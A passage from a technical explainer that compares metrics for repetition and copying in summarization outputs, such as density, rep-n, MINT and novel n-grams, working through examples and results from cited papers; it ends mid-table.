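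Fan and colleagues computed average scores on two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and the New York Times corpus, including scores for the human reference summaries and two systems that only extract sentences. One takes the first two sentences of the article. The other, TextRank, extracts the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. Their own models first generate a list of who did what to whom, and then write the summary. The table below gives the range across the four variants of these models.

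| Summaries | CNN/Daily Mail density | CNN/Daily Mail redundancy | New York Times density | New York Times redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.40 | 0.06 | 4.32 | 0.12 |
| First two sentences | 59.19 | 0.33 | 68.31 | 0.12 |
| TextRank | 36.44 | 7.94 | 49.11 | 0.65 |
| Seq2seq | 8.46 | 11.92 | 7.31 | 3.09 |
| Pointer-generator | 16.80 | 10.77 | 9.54 | 2.67 |
| Fan and colleagues' models | 11.55–13.03 | 5.20–5.97 | 8.33–8.73 | 0.83–1.29 |

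The neural models here date from 2018 and use recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced. The figures show how the two scores behave, but not how much current models repeat or copy.

The table shows that copying and repetition vary independently. The first two baselines consist entirely of copied sentences, yet on CNN/Daily Mail TextRank's redundancy is 24 times that of the opening sentences. TextRank chooses sentences that resemble the rest of the article, which probably makes them more likely to resemble each other. Seq2seq copies much less than either baseline but repeats itself the most, whereas people do little of either. Letting seq2seq copy, as the pointer-generator does, doubles density on CNN/Daily Mail but lowers redundancy by only about 10%.

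The first two sentences form one unbroken copied run, so their very high density score of 59.19 is their average length, about 59 tokens.

A three-word phrase that occurs twice adds 36 ÷ |S| to the score, and reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail average 56 tokens, so the smallest score above zero is typically about 0.64. If all the summaries were about 56 tokens long, the human average of 0.06 would mean that at most about one in eleven contained any repeat that counts. The seq2seq average of 11.92 is about what a 56-token summary would score if it contained the same 13-word run twice.

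The typical seq2seq summary may not have looked like that, because the squaring means a few very bad outputs can produce the same average. A 100-word output made of one 50-word passage written twice scores 100. If 12 summaries in 100 were like that and the others had no repeats, the average would be 12. Reporting the share of outputs that score above zero would separate these cases, but the table has only averages.

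Fan and colleagues mark lower density as better, and they take their models' lower scores relative to the pointer-generator as a sign that their models rephrase better. They caution that seq2seq's density is probably too low because the model can't produce words outside its vocabulary. An unknown name in the middle of a copied sentence splits one long fragment into two, as "ageing" did in the bridge article's opening sentence. A low density can therefore come from failed copying as well as from rewording. This matters less for redundancy, because a model that fails on the same name each time produces the same marker each time and the repeat stays intact, as in the Buhari summary.

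The comparison with the pointer-generator also needs care because Fan and colleagues' table almost certainly uses the more repetitive version, without the coverage device. Its ROUGE-1 there is 35.60, close to what See and colleagues reported for that version. Fan and colleagues tried a similar device on their own models and found no significant difference. However, their models had another advantage in redundancy, since they choose among candidate summaries during generation partly by penalizing long repeats. Even so, their redundancy on CNN/Daily Mail was more than 80 times that of the human references.

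Redundancy is much lower on the New York Times corpus than on CNN/Daily Mail for every system, and about a quarter as high for seq2seq. See and colleagues observed that repetition is especially pronounced when models write several sentences, and CNN/Daily Mail references average 3.75 sentences. Shorter outputs on the New York Times corpus could explain part of the gap, though the table doesn't give output lengths.

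The density figures for the human references are more puzzling because they are higher on the New York Times corpus than on CNN/Daily Mail, while Grusky and colleagues found CNN/Daily Mail the most extractive of the datasets they compared. Data preparation may explain some of this discrepancy. Fan and colleagues removed New York Times summaries of under 20 words and tried to remove those with information from outside the article, which cut the dataset by about 30%. They also replaced every number with "0".

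Replacing every number with 0 affects both scores. "Rose 12 percent" and "rose 30 percent" both become "rose 0 percent", so a summary that gives two different figures in the same form contains a repeated fragment, and a wrong number can count as part of a copied fragment. But the replacement would expose the constellation loop, because entries 48 to 88 would become identical. The list, which contributed nothing to the redundancy score, would then be one of the worst possible outputs by that score.

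## Other ways to count repetition

Fan and colleagues' redundancy score needs a procedure for picking out the repeated fragments, and the result depends on the details of that procedure. It is simpler to fix a length n in advance and count how many of the output's n-grams differ from one another:

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the output) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

rep-n = 1 − distinct-n

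Rep-n is the share of n-grams that have already occurred earlier in the output, so the first occurrence never counts as a repeat. For "the Senate proposed a tax bill; the Senate proposed a tax bill", which has 12 words, the figures are:

| n | All n-grams | Different n-grams | distinct-n | rep-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
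| 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every row has the same repeated six-word clause, but rep-n shrinks as n grows and reaches zero once n exceeds six. A rep-n figure therefore means little unless n is also given.

Some researchers combine several lengths. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, multiply three of the shares and subtract the product from 1:

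repetition = 1 − distinct-2 × distinct-3 × distinct-4

The Senate example scores 1 − 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.78. The score is 0 if no pair of words recurs, and it approaches 1 as the output turns into a loop. Unlike the redundancy score, it can't exceed 1.

To estimate how likely language models are to produce runaway answers, Eshra and colleagues prompted them with strings of characters from unrelated scripts, with no clear request, and counted an answer as degenerate if it scored at least 0.99. This threshold is very high. If an output is one passage written k times, its distinct-n is slightly more than 1/k, so its score stays below 1 − 1/k³. That limit is 0.875 for two copies and 0.984 for four, so it takes five copies to reach 0.99. An answer that is sensible for the first half and loops for the rest usually won't reach the threshold.

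Even so, the models often crossed the threshold. On one shared set of prompts, the estimated probability of doing so ranged from 0.6% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues caution that these figures allow comparisons between models but don't estimate how often ordinary users would see a loop.

### What a fixed length misses

Rep-n counts repeated n-grams without regard to how they are arranged. If 75 of the 1,021 4-grams in a 1,024-token output are repeats, rep-4 is 7.3%. The repeats could come from one 78-token paragraph written twice, or from 25 different six-token phrases used twice each, which a reader might not notice. The redundancy score squares the length of each repeat, so it is 23.8 for the paragraph and 3.5 for the phrases.

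Rep-n handles slightly altered repeats better than the redundancy score does. Suppose an output consists of a 20-word sentence written twice, and then the tenth word of the second copy is changed. Only the four 4-grams that contain the new word stop being repeats, so rep-4 falls from 0.46 to 0.35. The redundancy score falls from 40 to 18.1 because the change splits one long fragment in two.

Small changes do matter if they recur in every cycle of a loop. Suppose a model repeats a frame of c tokens, replacing one of them with a new token each time. Each cycle then adds two new bigrams, three new 3-grams and four new 4-grams. Over a long output, the shares of distinct bigrams, 3-grams and 4-grams approach 2/c, 3/c and 4/c, and the combined score approaches 1 − 24/c³. For a 13-token frame that limit is 0.989, so the output never reaches the 0.99 threshold, while output with a 14-token frame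 eventually does.

Eshra and colleagues give an example of this. An answer by Qwen3.5-9B ran to their cap of 20,003 tokens, mostly by repeating "Wait, I'll check if I should mention" with a different ending each time. It scored 0.9899, just under the threshold. A similar answer from the same model repeated one sentence frame with more than 370 different concepts, including dragons, prayer and parts of the body. GPT-OSS-20B crossed the threshold after only 636 tokens by repeating "Short", then recovered and asked what the user wanted. Its answer counted as degenerate repetition, while the first Qwen answer did not, even though it wasted about thirty times as many tokens. To catch such cases, Eshra and colleagues also measure length, with a separate threshold of 20,000 tokens.

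The Gemma model's constellation loop is the extreme case. If a script ignores punctuation, no bigram in the loop recurs, so rep-2, rep-3 and rep-4 are all zero for that stretch. Only rep-1, which counts single words, would detect the repetition of "Volans" across 41 entries.

Counting single words has a different problem. Xiao and Carenini (2020), in *Systematically Exploring Redundancy Reduction in Summarizing Long Documents*, used the share of distinct n-grams together with a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use over different words:

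NID = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of words in the text)

NID stands for "normalized inverse of diversity", and a higher value indicates more redundancy. The Senate example uses six different words twice each, so its entropy is log 6 and its NID is 1 − log 6 ÷ log 12 = 0.28. Any reordering of the 12 words has the same NID, even one in which no phrase recurs.

Xiao and Carenini applied NID to source documents and found that longer ones were more redundant. The average NID was 0.188 for XSum, a collection of news articles averaging 429 words, and 0.267 for scientific papers averaging 6,081 words. Scientific papers do repeat themselves, but part of the increase probably comes from the formula. Words like "the" make up about the same share of a text at any length, so entropy grows more slowly than the logarithm of the length, and NID rises even if the writer never repeats a point. The share of distinct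 n-grams also tends to fall as texts get longer, so Xiao and Carenini removed very common words before computing it.

### Bad text that hardly repeats

A low rep-n isn't evidence of good writing. In *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web pages and had them write fixed-length passages without a prompt. They measured rep-4 and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a set of generated texts is more similar to a set of human ones.

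The models differ in how they choose words. LangFlow starts from random noise and revises the whole passage many times before choosing any word. DSpark-Markov runs its main network once and then picks words from left to right, with access only to the previous word. DSpark-RNN also works from left to right but has a memory of earlier words.

| Model | rep-4 at 128 tokens | MAUVE at 128 tokens | rep-4 at 1,024 tokens | MAUVE at 1,024 tokens |
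|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | 0.45% | 0.639 | 7.33% | 0.837 |
| DSpark-RNN | 0.03% | 0.268 | 0.24% | 0.078 |
| DSpark-Markov | 0.01% | 0.022 | 0.03% | 0.010 |

At both lengths, the model that repeated the most was closest to human text, and the one that repeated the least was furthest from it. DSpark-Markov's writing helps explain this. One passage begins "events when hard to a good focus on Wednesday", and the rest is no clearer. Text that never stays on a subject is unlikely to repeat the same four words.

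More repetition didn't guarantee better text either. Chen and colleagues trained another version of DSpark-Markov to match a stronger model's predictions. Its rep-4 at 1,024 tokens rose to 1.15%, but its MAUVE score was still only 0.009.

It's hard to say whether 7.33% is too much. Ordinary writing repeats some 4-grams, such as names and set phrases, so the right comparison would be the rate in human passages of the same length. Chen and colleagues' table of repetition figures has no row for human text. They do treat the 7.33% as a weakness of LangFlow, and conclude that neither this count nor their measure of vocabulary is enough to judge quality.

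### Comparing whole sentences

N-gram counts rely on exact matches, but people often repeat a point in slightly different words, and scientific papers do so by design. *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Local Coherence in Summarization* (Cardenas, Gallé and Cohen, 2022) shows an astronomy paper that gives the same result in two sections, first as "detected 12 of them at least at one frequency" and later as "detected 12 of the observed sources at least at one frequency". A summariser that copies the paper's most important sentences could easily take both.

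The average ROUGE-L F1 over all pairs of sentences, used in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*, can catch this. The two astronomy phrases share eight words in the same order, so they score 2 × 8 ÷ (9 + 11) = 0.80. The Senate example scores 1 when split into two sentences. Changing "a" to "one" in the second sentence lowers this only to 0.83, whereas it cut the redundancy score by three quarters.

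Averaging over all pairs has a drawback, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sentences. Three sentences form 3 pairs, while ten sentences form 45, so a single duplicate almost disappears in the average. Akter and Karmaker (2023), in *Redundancy Aware Multiple Reference Based Gainwise Evaluation of Extractive Summarization*, avoid this by finding the highest similarity between each sentence and any other, and averaging those values. The table compares the two methods for summaries whose sentences are either identical or have nothing in common:

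| Summary | Average over all pairs | Average of each sentence's highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences, one of them written twice | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 sentences, one of them written twice | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10 sentences, five written twice each | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 10 sentences, all the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest-similarity method is better at finding a single duplicate, but unlike the all-pairs average, it can't distinguish a summary that makes five points twice from one that makes the same point ten times.

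Akter and Karmaker added their redundancy measure to Sem-nCG, a score for summaries made of copied sentences. Sem-nCG ranks the source's sentences by how similar they are to a reference summary, and gives a system credit according to how highly its chosen sentences rank. The new version is:

score = λ × Sem-nCG + (1 − λ) × (1 − redundancy)

Akter and Karmaker recommend setting λ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. If a system picks three top-ranked sentences and two of them are identical, its redundancy is at least 0.67 and its score is at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67. In their example, a summary of an article about the television series *Poldark*, one sentence appears twice in both the summary and the article. A system that extracts sentences can copy repetition from the source.

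One of the options that Akter and Karmaker tested for measuring the similarity between two sentences uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The main attraction of such measures is that they can detect similar meanings in sentences that share no words. For example, "Drivers face delays" and "Motorists will lose time" have no word in common, so n-gram counts and ROUGE-L would show no overlap between them, but their embeddings should be fairly close.

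Embeddings can miss contradictions. "The repairs will cost three million euros" and "The repairs will cost four million euros" are likely to have almost identical embeddings, though the second contradicts the first. Two sentences about the same subject usually have some similarity even if each adds something new, so a summary without redundancy won't score 0, and the typical score depends on the network that produced the embeddings. In Akter and Karmaker's comparison with expert ratings, counting shared words with ROUGE worked about as well as, and if anything slightly better than, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words. They only looked at summaries made of copied sentences, though, where a system has less chance to restate a point in new words.

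All sentence-based measures depend on where sentences end. Fan and colleagues wrote their Senate example with a semicolon, so a script that splits text at full stops would find one sentence and nothing to compare it with. A long run of "Short Short Short" would cause the same problem. Cardenas and colleagues argue that automatic scores also depend so strongly on summary length that a fair comparison requires summaries of about the same size, and they designed their systems to aim for a fixed number of tokens.

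### Repetition between outputs

A system can avoid repeating itself within any one output and still write the same phrases for every source. None of the measures so far would register this, because each looks at one output at a time. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, compared the summaries that a system wrote for different sources. Their main figure is the share of summaries that contain at least one run of four or more words also found in another summary from the same set. They calculated it for human summaries and for three models from 2019 and 2020:

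| Dataset | Human | Pegasus | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medical evidence | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| XSum (news) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models reused phrases clearly more often than people did on news, but there was no real difference on Reddit posts. On scientific papers, almost every human abstract shares a four-word phrase with another, so the score can hardly go higher. Because one shared phrase is enough for a summary to count as repetitive, the score also rises with the length of the summaries and the number in the set. Dividing by the size of the set doesn't correct for the number of summaries, because each summary in a larger set has more others to match.

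Salkar and colleagues also score individual summaries:

R = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + 1)

Each N is the number of summaries that contain a given repeated n-gram from the summary being scored. One phrase, "click here for all the latest transfer news", appeared in 73 of the 11,490 summaries that Pegasus wrote for CNN/Daily Mail, but nowhere in the training or test data. If only the whole phrase counts, a summary with no other repeated phrase scores log(73 + 1) = 4.3 (natural log). But the eight words contain 15 runs of four or more words, and each run occurs in at least 73 summaries. If all 15 count, as a literal reading of the formula suggests, the score is at least 7.0.

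Salkar and colleagues then ran a regression on 731,406 summaries to separate the effect of the model from those of summary length and the choice of data. BART scored 1.79 higher than human writers, so the sum inside the logarithm was about six times as large. T5 and Pegasus scored close to human writers. BART wrote longer summaries than the others, but it was still by far the most repetitive when they capped summary length.

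Stock phrases became more common when a model worked on material unlike its training data. After training on scientific papers, BART put "this paper reports the results of an investigation" into 143 summaries of news articles, including one about a murder case. The phrase occurs in only 2 of the 203,037 training inputs, though shorter pieces of it appear more often.

In medical summaries, a stock phrase can change the conclusion. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined systems that write the conclusions of medical literature reviews from the abstracts of the studies they cover. Some 7-grams appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, or around 330 of the 470 in the test set. One recurring phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". That may well be the correct conclusion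 for a given review, but a system that repeats it regardless of the evidence will sometimes be wrong.

The choice of n made a large difference here as well. Salkar and colleagues' medical figures are close, at 0.88 for people and 1.00 for BART, and Wang and colleagues describe the earlier work as finding about the same amount of repetition in both. But repeated 10-grams were negligible in the human conclusions, while some systems had them in more than 80% of their summaries.

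Most of the phrases came from the training data. Up to 90% of the long n-grams also occurred in the training summaries, while almost none occurred in the studies being summarised. Some of these phrases appeared up to 500 times as often in the systems' output as in the training summaries. Coverage and density wouldn't show this form of copying, because they compare the output only with its source.

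### Books and other long texts

In a text the length of a novel, any fixed n is an arbitrary choice. Common short phrases recur by the thousand, and a writer may also come back to a much longer passage. Tanaka-Ishii therefore counts repeats at every length. For blocks of m characters, the count is

Dₘ = Tₘ − Kₘ

where Tₘ is the number of blocks in the text and Kₘ is the number of different ones. For "banana":

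| m | Blocks | Tₘ | Kₘ | Dₘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, n, a, n, a | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | ba, an, na, an, na | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | ban, ana, nan, ana | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | bana, anan, nana | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Dividing Dₘ by Tₘ gives rep-m, so this is the same count as before, but in characters and for all block lengths at once. The raw values depend mostly on the length of the text, so they are unsuitable for comparing writers. Tanaka-Ishii uses them to estimate a more stable quantity: how fast the variety of blocks grows as the blocks get longer.

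Tanaka-Ishii starts with the probability that two randomly chosen positions in a text hold the same block. In "banana" the two-letter blocks have shares of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, so the probability is (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.36. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is an entropy, here 1.47 bits. Longer blocks match less often, so entropy rises with block length m, but it rises more slowly in a text that reuses its own wording. Tanaka-Ishii corrects for text length and then fits two curves to the rise, one growing as m^β and the other as (log m)^γ. In both, a smaller exponent means more reuse.

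Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 long stories in 20 parts, and Tanaka-Ishii compared them with books of similar length from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older works. These are the average exponents:

| Model | Average length in characters | β, model | β, books | γ, model | γ, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
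| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

The figures for books stay within a fairly narrow range, while those for the models generally rise from older to newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo reused its wording slightly more than human authors, and the GPT-5 models reused it clearly less. Tanaka-Ishii thinks the models refer back to earlier parts of a text less than people do. If so, a score that treats less repetition as better would rate the newer models higher for writing less like people.

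Other explanations are possible. The Gutenberg sample covers many authors and isn't limited to English, whereas each model answered the same English prompt a hundred times. Human books varied much more from one to the next than the models' stories did. The exponents also rose across models when Tanaka-Ishii asked for essays or scientific articles, although they were lower for the scientific articles. The study had no human texts of those kinds for comparison. It tested only OpenAI models, and OpenAI has since released newer ones.

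Earlier work on long texts looked only at the longest run that occurs twice. By that measure, GPT-5 is close to human authors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has unusually long repeats. But the result depends on one or two passages per text, and for 7 of the 100 books matched to GPT-5 the method gave no usable estimate. The result also varies with what counts as one text. In the complete works of Shakespeare, repeated runs reach about 350 characters, which Tanaka-Ishii attributes partly to redundancy in the collection as a whole.

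## Other ways to measure rewording

Density is not the most common measure of copying. More papers report the share of novel n-grams, which are n-grams that occur in the output but not in the source:

novel-n = (n-grams in the output that don't occur in the source) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

See and colleagues compared their models with human references this way. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) released a summary-scoring toolkit that reports the share alongside coverage and density. IBM's *Abstractness evaluation metric* applies it to summaries and retrieval-augmented answers.

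These are the shares for the four bridge summaries:

| Summary | novel-1 | novel-2 | novel-3 | novel-4 | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 12.33 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.92 |
| Reworded | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Repetitive | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Novel-1 is 1 minus coverage. The scores for longer n-grams depend on word order, as density does, but they change less after a single edit. Changing "old" to "ageing" in the article's opening sentence halves its density, while novel-2 rises from 0 to only 0.15 and novel-4 from 0 to 0.36.

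The copied summary doesn't score 0 at every n because the n-grams that span the join between its two sentences are new. *Synthesizing Scientific Summaries* (2024) avoids this problem by counting new words instead of new n-grams, where a word is new only if it lies in no copied n-gram. The copied summary then scores 0 for every n up to 10, and the mixed summary's score at n = 3 drops from 0.70 to 0.58.

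*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) reports that 14% of the words, 50% of the bigrams and 80% of the 4-grams in the human references for CNN/Daily Mail were novel. For the pointer-generator with its repetition penalty, the figures were 0.07%, 2% and 10%.

Current models reword far more than older ones. In *Not too long do read*, 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33–40% for the five language models. For 3-grams, the gap is narrower (95% compared with 88–93%) because even light rewording changes almost every three-word sequence. Shorter n-grams are therefore more informative for texts like these.

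Even random words raise the share. When Kryściński and colleagues inserted some into their model's summaries, the share of novel words rose from 2.47% to 3.12%, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 39.21 to 38.62. (The paper gives the insertion rate as 0.0005 per word, which is too low to add 0.65 points. It was probably 0.005, the lowest rate in the paper's plots.)

They also worried that very short summaries could reach a high share with only a few new words. When they used the measure as a training reward, they multiplied it by the ratio of output length to reference length. A summary half as long as its reference gets half the credit, but one twice as long gets double, so the reward can exceed 1.

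### Sentence by sentence

An average over a whole summary doesn't show how the writer produced each sentence. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, a paper about checking summaries for faithfulness, sort sentences into types of copying:

1. **Sentence extraction:** the summary sentence is identical to a source sentence.
2. **Span extraction:** it is an unbroken part of one source sentence.
3. **Word extraction:** it is what remains of one source sentence after deleting words.
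4. **Perfect fusion:** it joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order.

A whole sentence also meets the definition of a span, so each sentence gets the first label on the list that fits.

The paper's example of word extraction is "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers", from a source sentence that also includes where Joejoe lives and that the followers are on Instagram. The same six words would be a fusion if the source had one sentence about Joejoe living in Las Vegas and another beginning "He has almost 60,000 followers". Density is 3.33 in both cases because the copied fragments are the same, but the fusion is only correct if "he" refers to Joejoe. Another of the paper's examples, "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898", makes the same kind of error as the Buhari summary by giving the woman's date of birth as the date of her death.

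The table gives the percentage of sentences of each type on CNN/Daily Mail, with the share of novel 3-grams for comparison. FastRL selects sentences and then rewrites them, and BERTSum is a Transformer model.

| Summaries | Whole sentence | Span | Words deleted | Two sentences fused | More fused | None of these | Novel 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 59 | 71 |
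| Pointer-generator | 35 | 34 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| FastRL | 9 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| BERTSum | 0 | 14 | 53 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 23 |

The paper labels the fifth column as fusions of two or more sentences, but the label must mean more than two, because several figures in that column are lower than those for exactly two. The "none of these" column gives the remainder.

FastRL and BERTSum have nearly the same share of novel 3-grams, but they copy differently. Half of FastRL's sentences are whole source sentences or unbroken parts of them, while BERTSum mostly deletes words from the middle of source sentences. In Durmus and colleagues' figures, 9% of the human sentences come from deleting words in one source sentence, and all the types of copying together account for 41%, although they write that deletion accounts for almost half.

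The types rarely apply to more heavily reworded data. On XSum, where the reference is a single introductory sentence, fewer than 2% of the human sentences fit any of them. The pointer-generator also reworded more when trained on XSum, with 74% novel bigrams compared with 3% on CNN/Daily Mail, so the training data had a larger effect than the choice of model.

The types also require exact matches, so a copied sentence with one word replaced by a synonym fits none of them and ends up in the same group as a complete paraphrase.

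### MINT

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, wanted a single score that would still recognise copying after small edits. MINT, short for "metric for lexical independence of generated text", combines five measures of overlap:

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

Each pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the source, or 1 − novel-n. The last component, lcsr, is the length of the longest common subsequence of source and output, divided by the length of the output. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so it is closer to the lowest values than an ordinary average is. The score ranges from 0 for pure copying to 1 for complete rewording.

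The score leaves out density, which has no upper limit, so that it stays between 0 and 1 and can be averaged with measures of factual accuracy on the same scale. It includes the longest common subsequence because a subsequence can skip over a changed word, whereas any n-gram that contains the word stops matching.

Their example is a news sentence that begins "the supreme court reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas" and ends "which have raised questions". The output replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that". Both versions have 15 words, and the copied fragments have 5, 5 and 3 words. Coverage is 13 ÷ 15 = 0.87, and density is (25 + 25 + 9) ÷ 15 = 3.93, compared with 15 for a full copy. Swapping only two words reduces density by almost three quarters.

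The components of MINT are:

| Component | Copied | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 13 | 15 | 0.87 |
| p₂ | 10 | 14 | 0.71 |
| p₃ | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| p₄ | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| lcsr | 13 | 15 | 0.87 |

The harmonic mean is 0.58, so MINT is 0.42. (The paper gives the common subsequence as 12 words, but counting them gives 13, and MINT rounds to 0.42 either way.)

The court sentence's MINT score of 0.42 makes it look much more reworded than a typical BART summary, even though it has only two synonyms. Dreyer and colleagues found an average of 0.17 for BART's summaries on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.60 for the human references. Including the common subsequence lowers the court sentence's score only from 0.46 to 0.42, because the low p₃ and p₄ dominate the harmonic mean.

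The harmonic mean is 0 if any component is 0, so without a correction, any text with no copied 4-gram would get a MINT of exactly 1. Dreyer and colleagues therefore smooth the n-gram counts by averaging each one with its neighbours. If only the counts of copied n-grams are smoothed, the reworded bridge summary scores 0.98 and the court sentence 0.41.

The common subsequence also overstates copying when the source is long. In one set of summaries that Dreyer and colleagues generated for XSum, only 4% of the 4-grams came from the article, but the common subsequence covered 50% of each summary on average. An article of a few hundred words contains "the", "to" and "of" in almost any order, so much of any summary will match.

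Dreyer and colleagues report a high correlation between MINT and density, but their averages show where the two measures differ. They ran the same model several times, pushing it toward more or less copying. When the model copied most, density on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 28.9 to 15.4 between settings, while MINT rose only from 0.09 to 0.17. When it reworded most, one set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and one set of XSum summaries both had a density of 2.2, but their MINT scores were 0.70 and 0.84. Density is thus better at separating long copied passages from very long ones, and MINT is better at separating degrees of rewording.

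### Order

Unlike density, MINT depends on the order of the copied passages. Swapping the two sentences of the copied bridge summary leaves density at 12.33, but the longest common subsequence shrinks from 24 words to 14 and MINT rises from 0.06 to 0.17.

Some researchers separately measure how closely a summary follows the order of its source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, match each summary sentence to the source passage that shares the most words with it. They then compute Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of summary sentences and is 1 if all pairs follow the source's order and −1 if all are reversed. On five datasets, language models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the source's order more closely than human writers, with tau higher by 0.03 to 0.19.

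Liu and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to reorganise the content. That is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the difference. A reworded sentence shares little wording with its source passage, so the method is more likely to match it to the wrong one, which pulls tau toward 0. The human summaries had a more varied vocabulary, so some of their apparent reordering may be rewording.

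### Comparing the output with a reference

The right amount of rewording depends on the task, so some measures use a human reference as the standard. *BLooP* (2026) introduces a method that steers language models toward word pairs from the source. Its evaluation measures the share of the output's novel n-grams that also occur in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's novel n-grams that the output contains (recall). On CNN/Daily Mail, the method lowered a Llama model's recall and slightly raised its precision. The model used fewer new phrases, but a somewhat larger share of them also appeared in the reference.

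Bannihatti Kumar and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Are Abstractive Summarization Models truly 'Abstractive'?*, compare embeddings instead of words. Their AbsExtScore is the share of a system's summaries that are closer to an extractive system's summary than to the reference. BART scored 0.72 on CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum it scored 0.13 or 0.47, depending on the extractive system.

Embeddings represent mainly meaning, so a summary that makes the same points as the extractive one in entirely new words could still count as extractive. In a small pilot, the score had 76% agreement with human judgements. Only 62 of the 150 judgements remained after those made in under 15 seconds were removed.

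In July 2026, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, proposed two further scores for a system's output:

Summary Abstraction = 2SO ÷ (S + O) × (1 − c)³

Abstraction Ratio = (1 − c)³ ÷ (1 − c_ref)³

S and O are the lengths of the output and the source in words, and c is the share of the output that overlaps with the source, measured by words, bigrams or longest common subsequence. c_ref is the corresponding share for the reference. A ratio of 1 means the output is as reworded as the reference, and a higher ratio means it is more reworded.

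Summary Abstraction's first factor is the harmonic mean of the source and summary lengths, included because the share of novel n-grams ignores the length of the source. But the factor changes little with source length. For a 20-word summary, it is 33 if the source has 100 words and 40 if it has 10,000. Doubling the length of the summary nearly doubles the factor, so Summary Abstraction, like density, is hard to compare between outputs of different lengths.

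The cube spreads out the scores of outputs that are mostly copied, so one with 5% new words gets about 16 times the factor of one with 2%. It also lets a few outputs dominate an average. BART's summaries of XSum articles had a mean word overlap of 0.97. A 60-word summary of a 400-word article with exactly that overlap would score 0.003, but the reported average is 0.52. Nearly all of that average must come from a few summaries with many new words.

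The abstract describes a test on 100 XSum documents, but the results cover 50 from XSum and 50 from CNN/Daily Mail. Four models summarised them. On both datasets, Pegasus and mT5, which reworded the text, scored higher on Summary Abstraction than BART and a smaller version of BART, which copied it. Plain overlap separates the two groups just as clearly, at 0.97 for both copying models and 0.68 to 0.75 for the others.

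Katwe and colleagues also treat a bigram Abstraction Ratio above 2 as a sign that a summary is at high risk of containing fabricated content. Pegasus exceeded this threshold on 22 of the 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles. But nobody checked those 22 summaries for errors, so the test can't show that the threshold finds them.

The bridge article suggests that the ratio often won't show whether a summary is faithful. With the mixed summary as the reference, the reworded summary is faithful but has a ratio of 20.8, far into the high-risk range. "The council expects the repairs to cost four million euros" gets the cost wrong but has a ratio of 0.23, which the paper's thresholds classify as too extractive.

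### The measures side by side

The table below shows the main measures for edited versions of the bridge texts. The last two rows are 20-word outputs, each with ten new words and ten copied from the article. In one, the copied words form a sentence, and in the other they are single words scattered among the new ones. MINT includes the smoothing, and Summary Abstraction uses bigrams.

| Output | Coverage | Density | novel-2 | Type of copying | MINT | Summary Abstraction |
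|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
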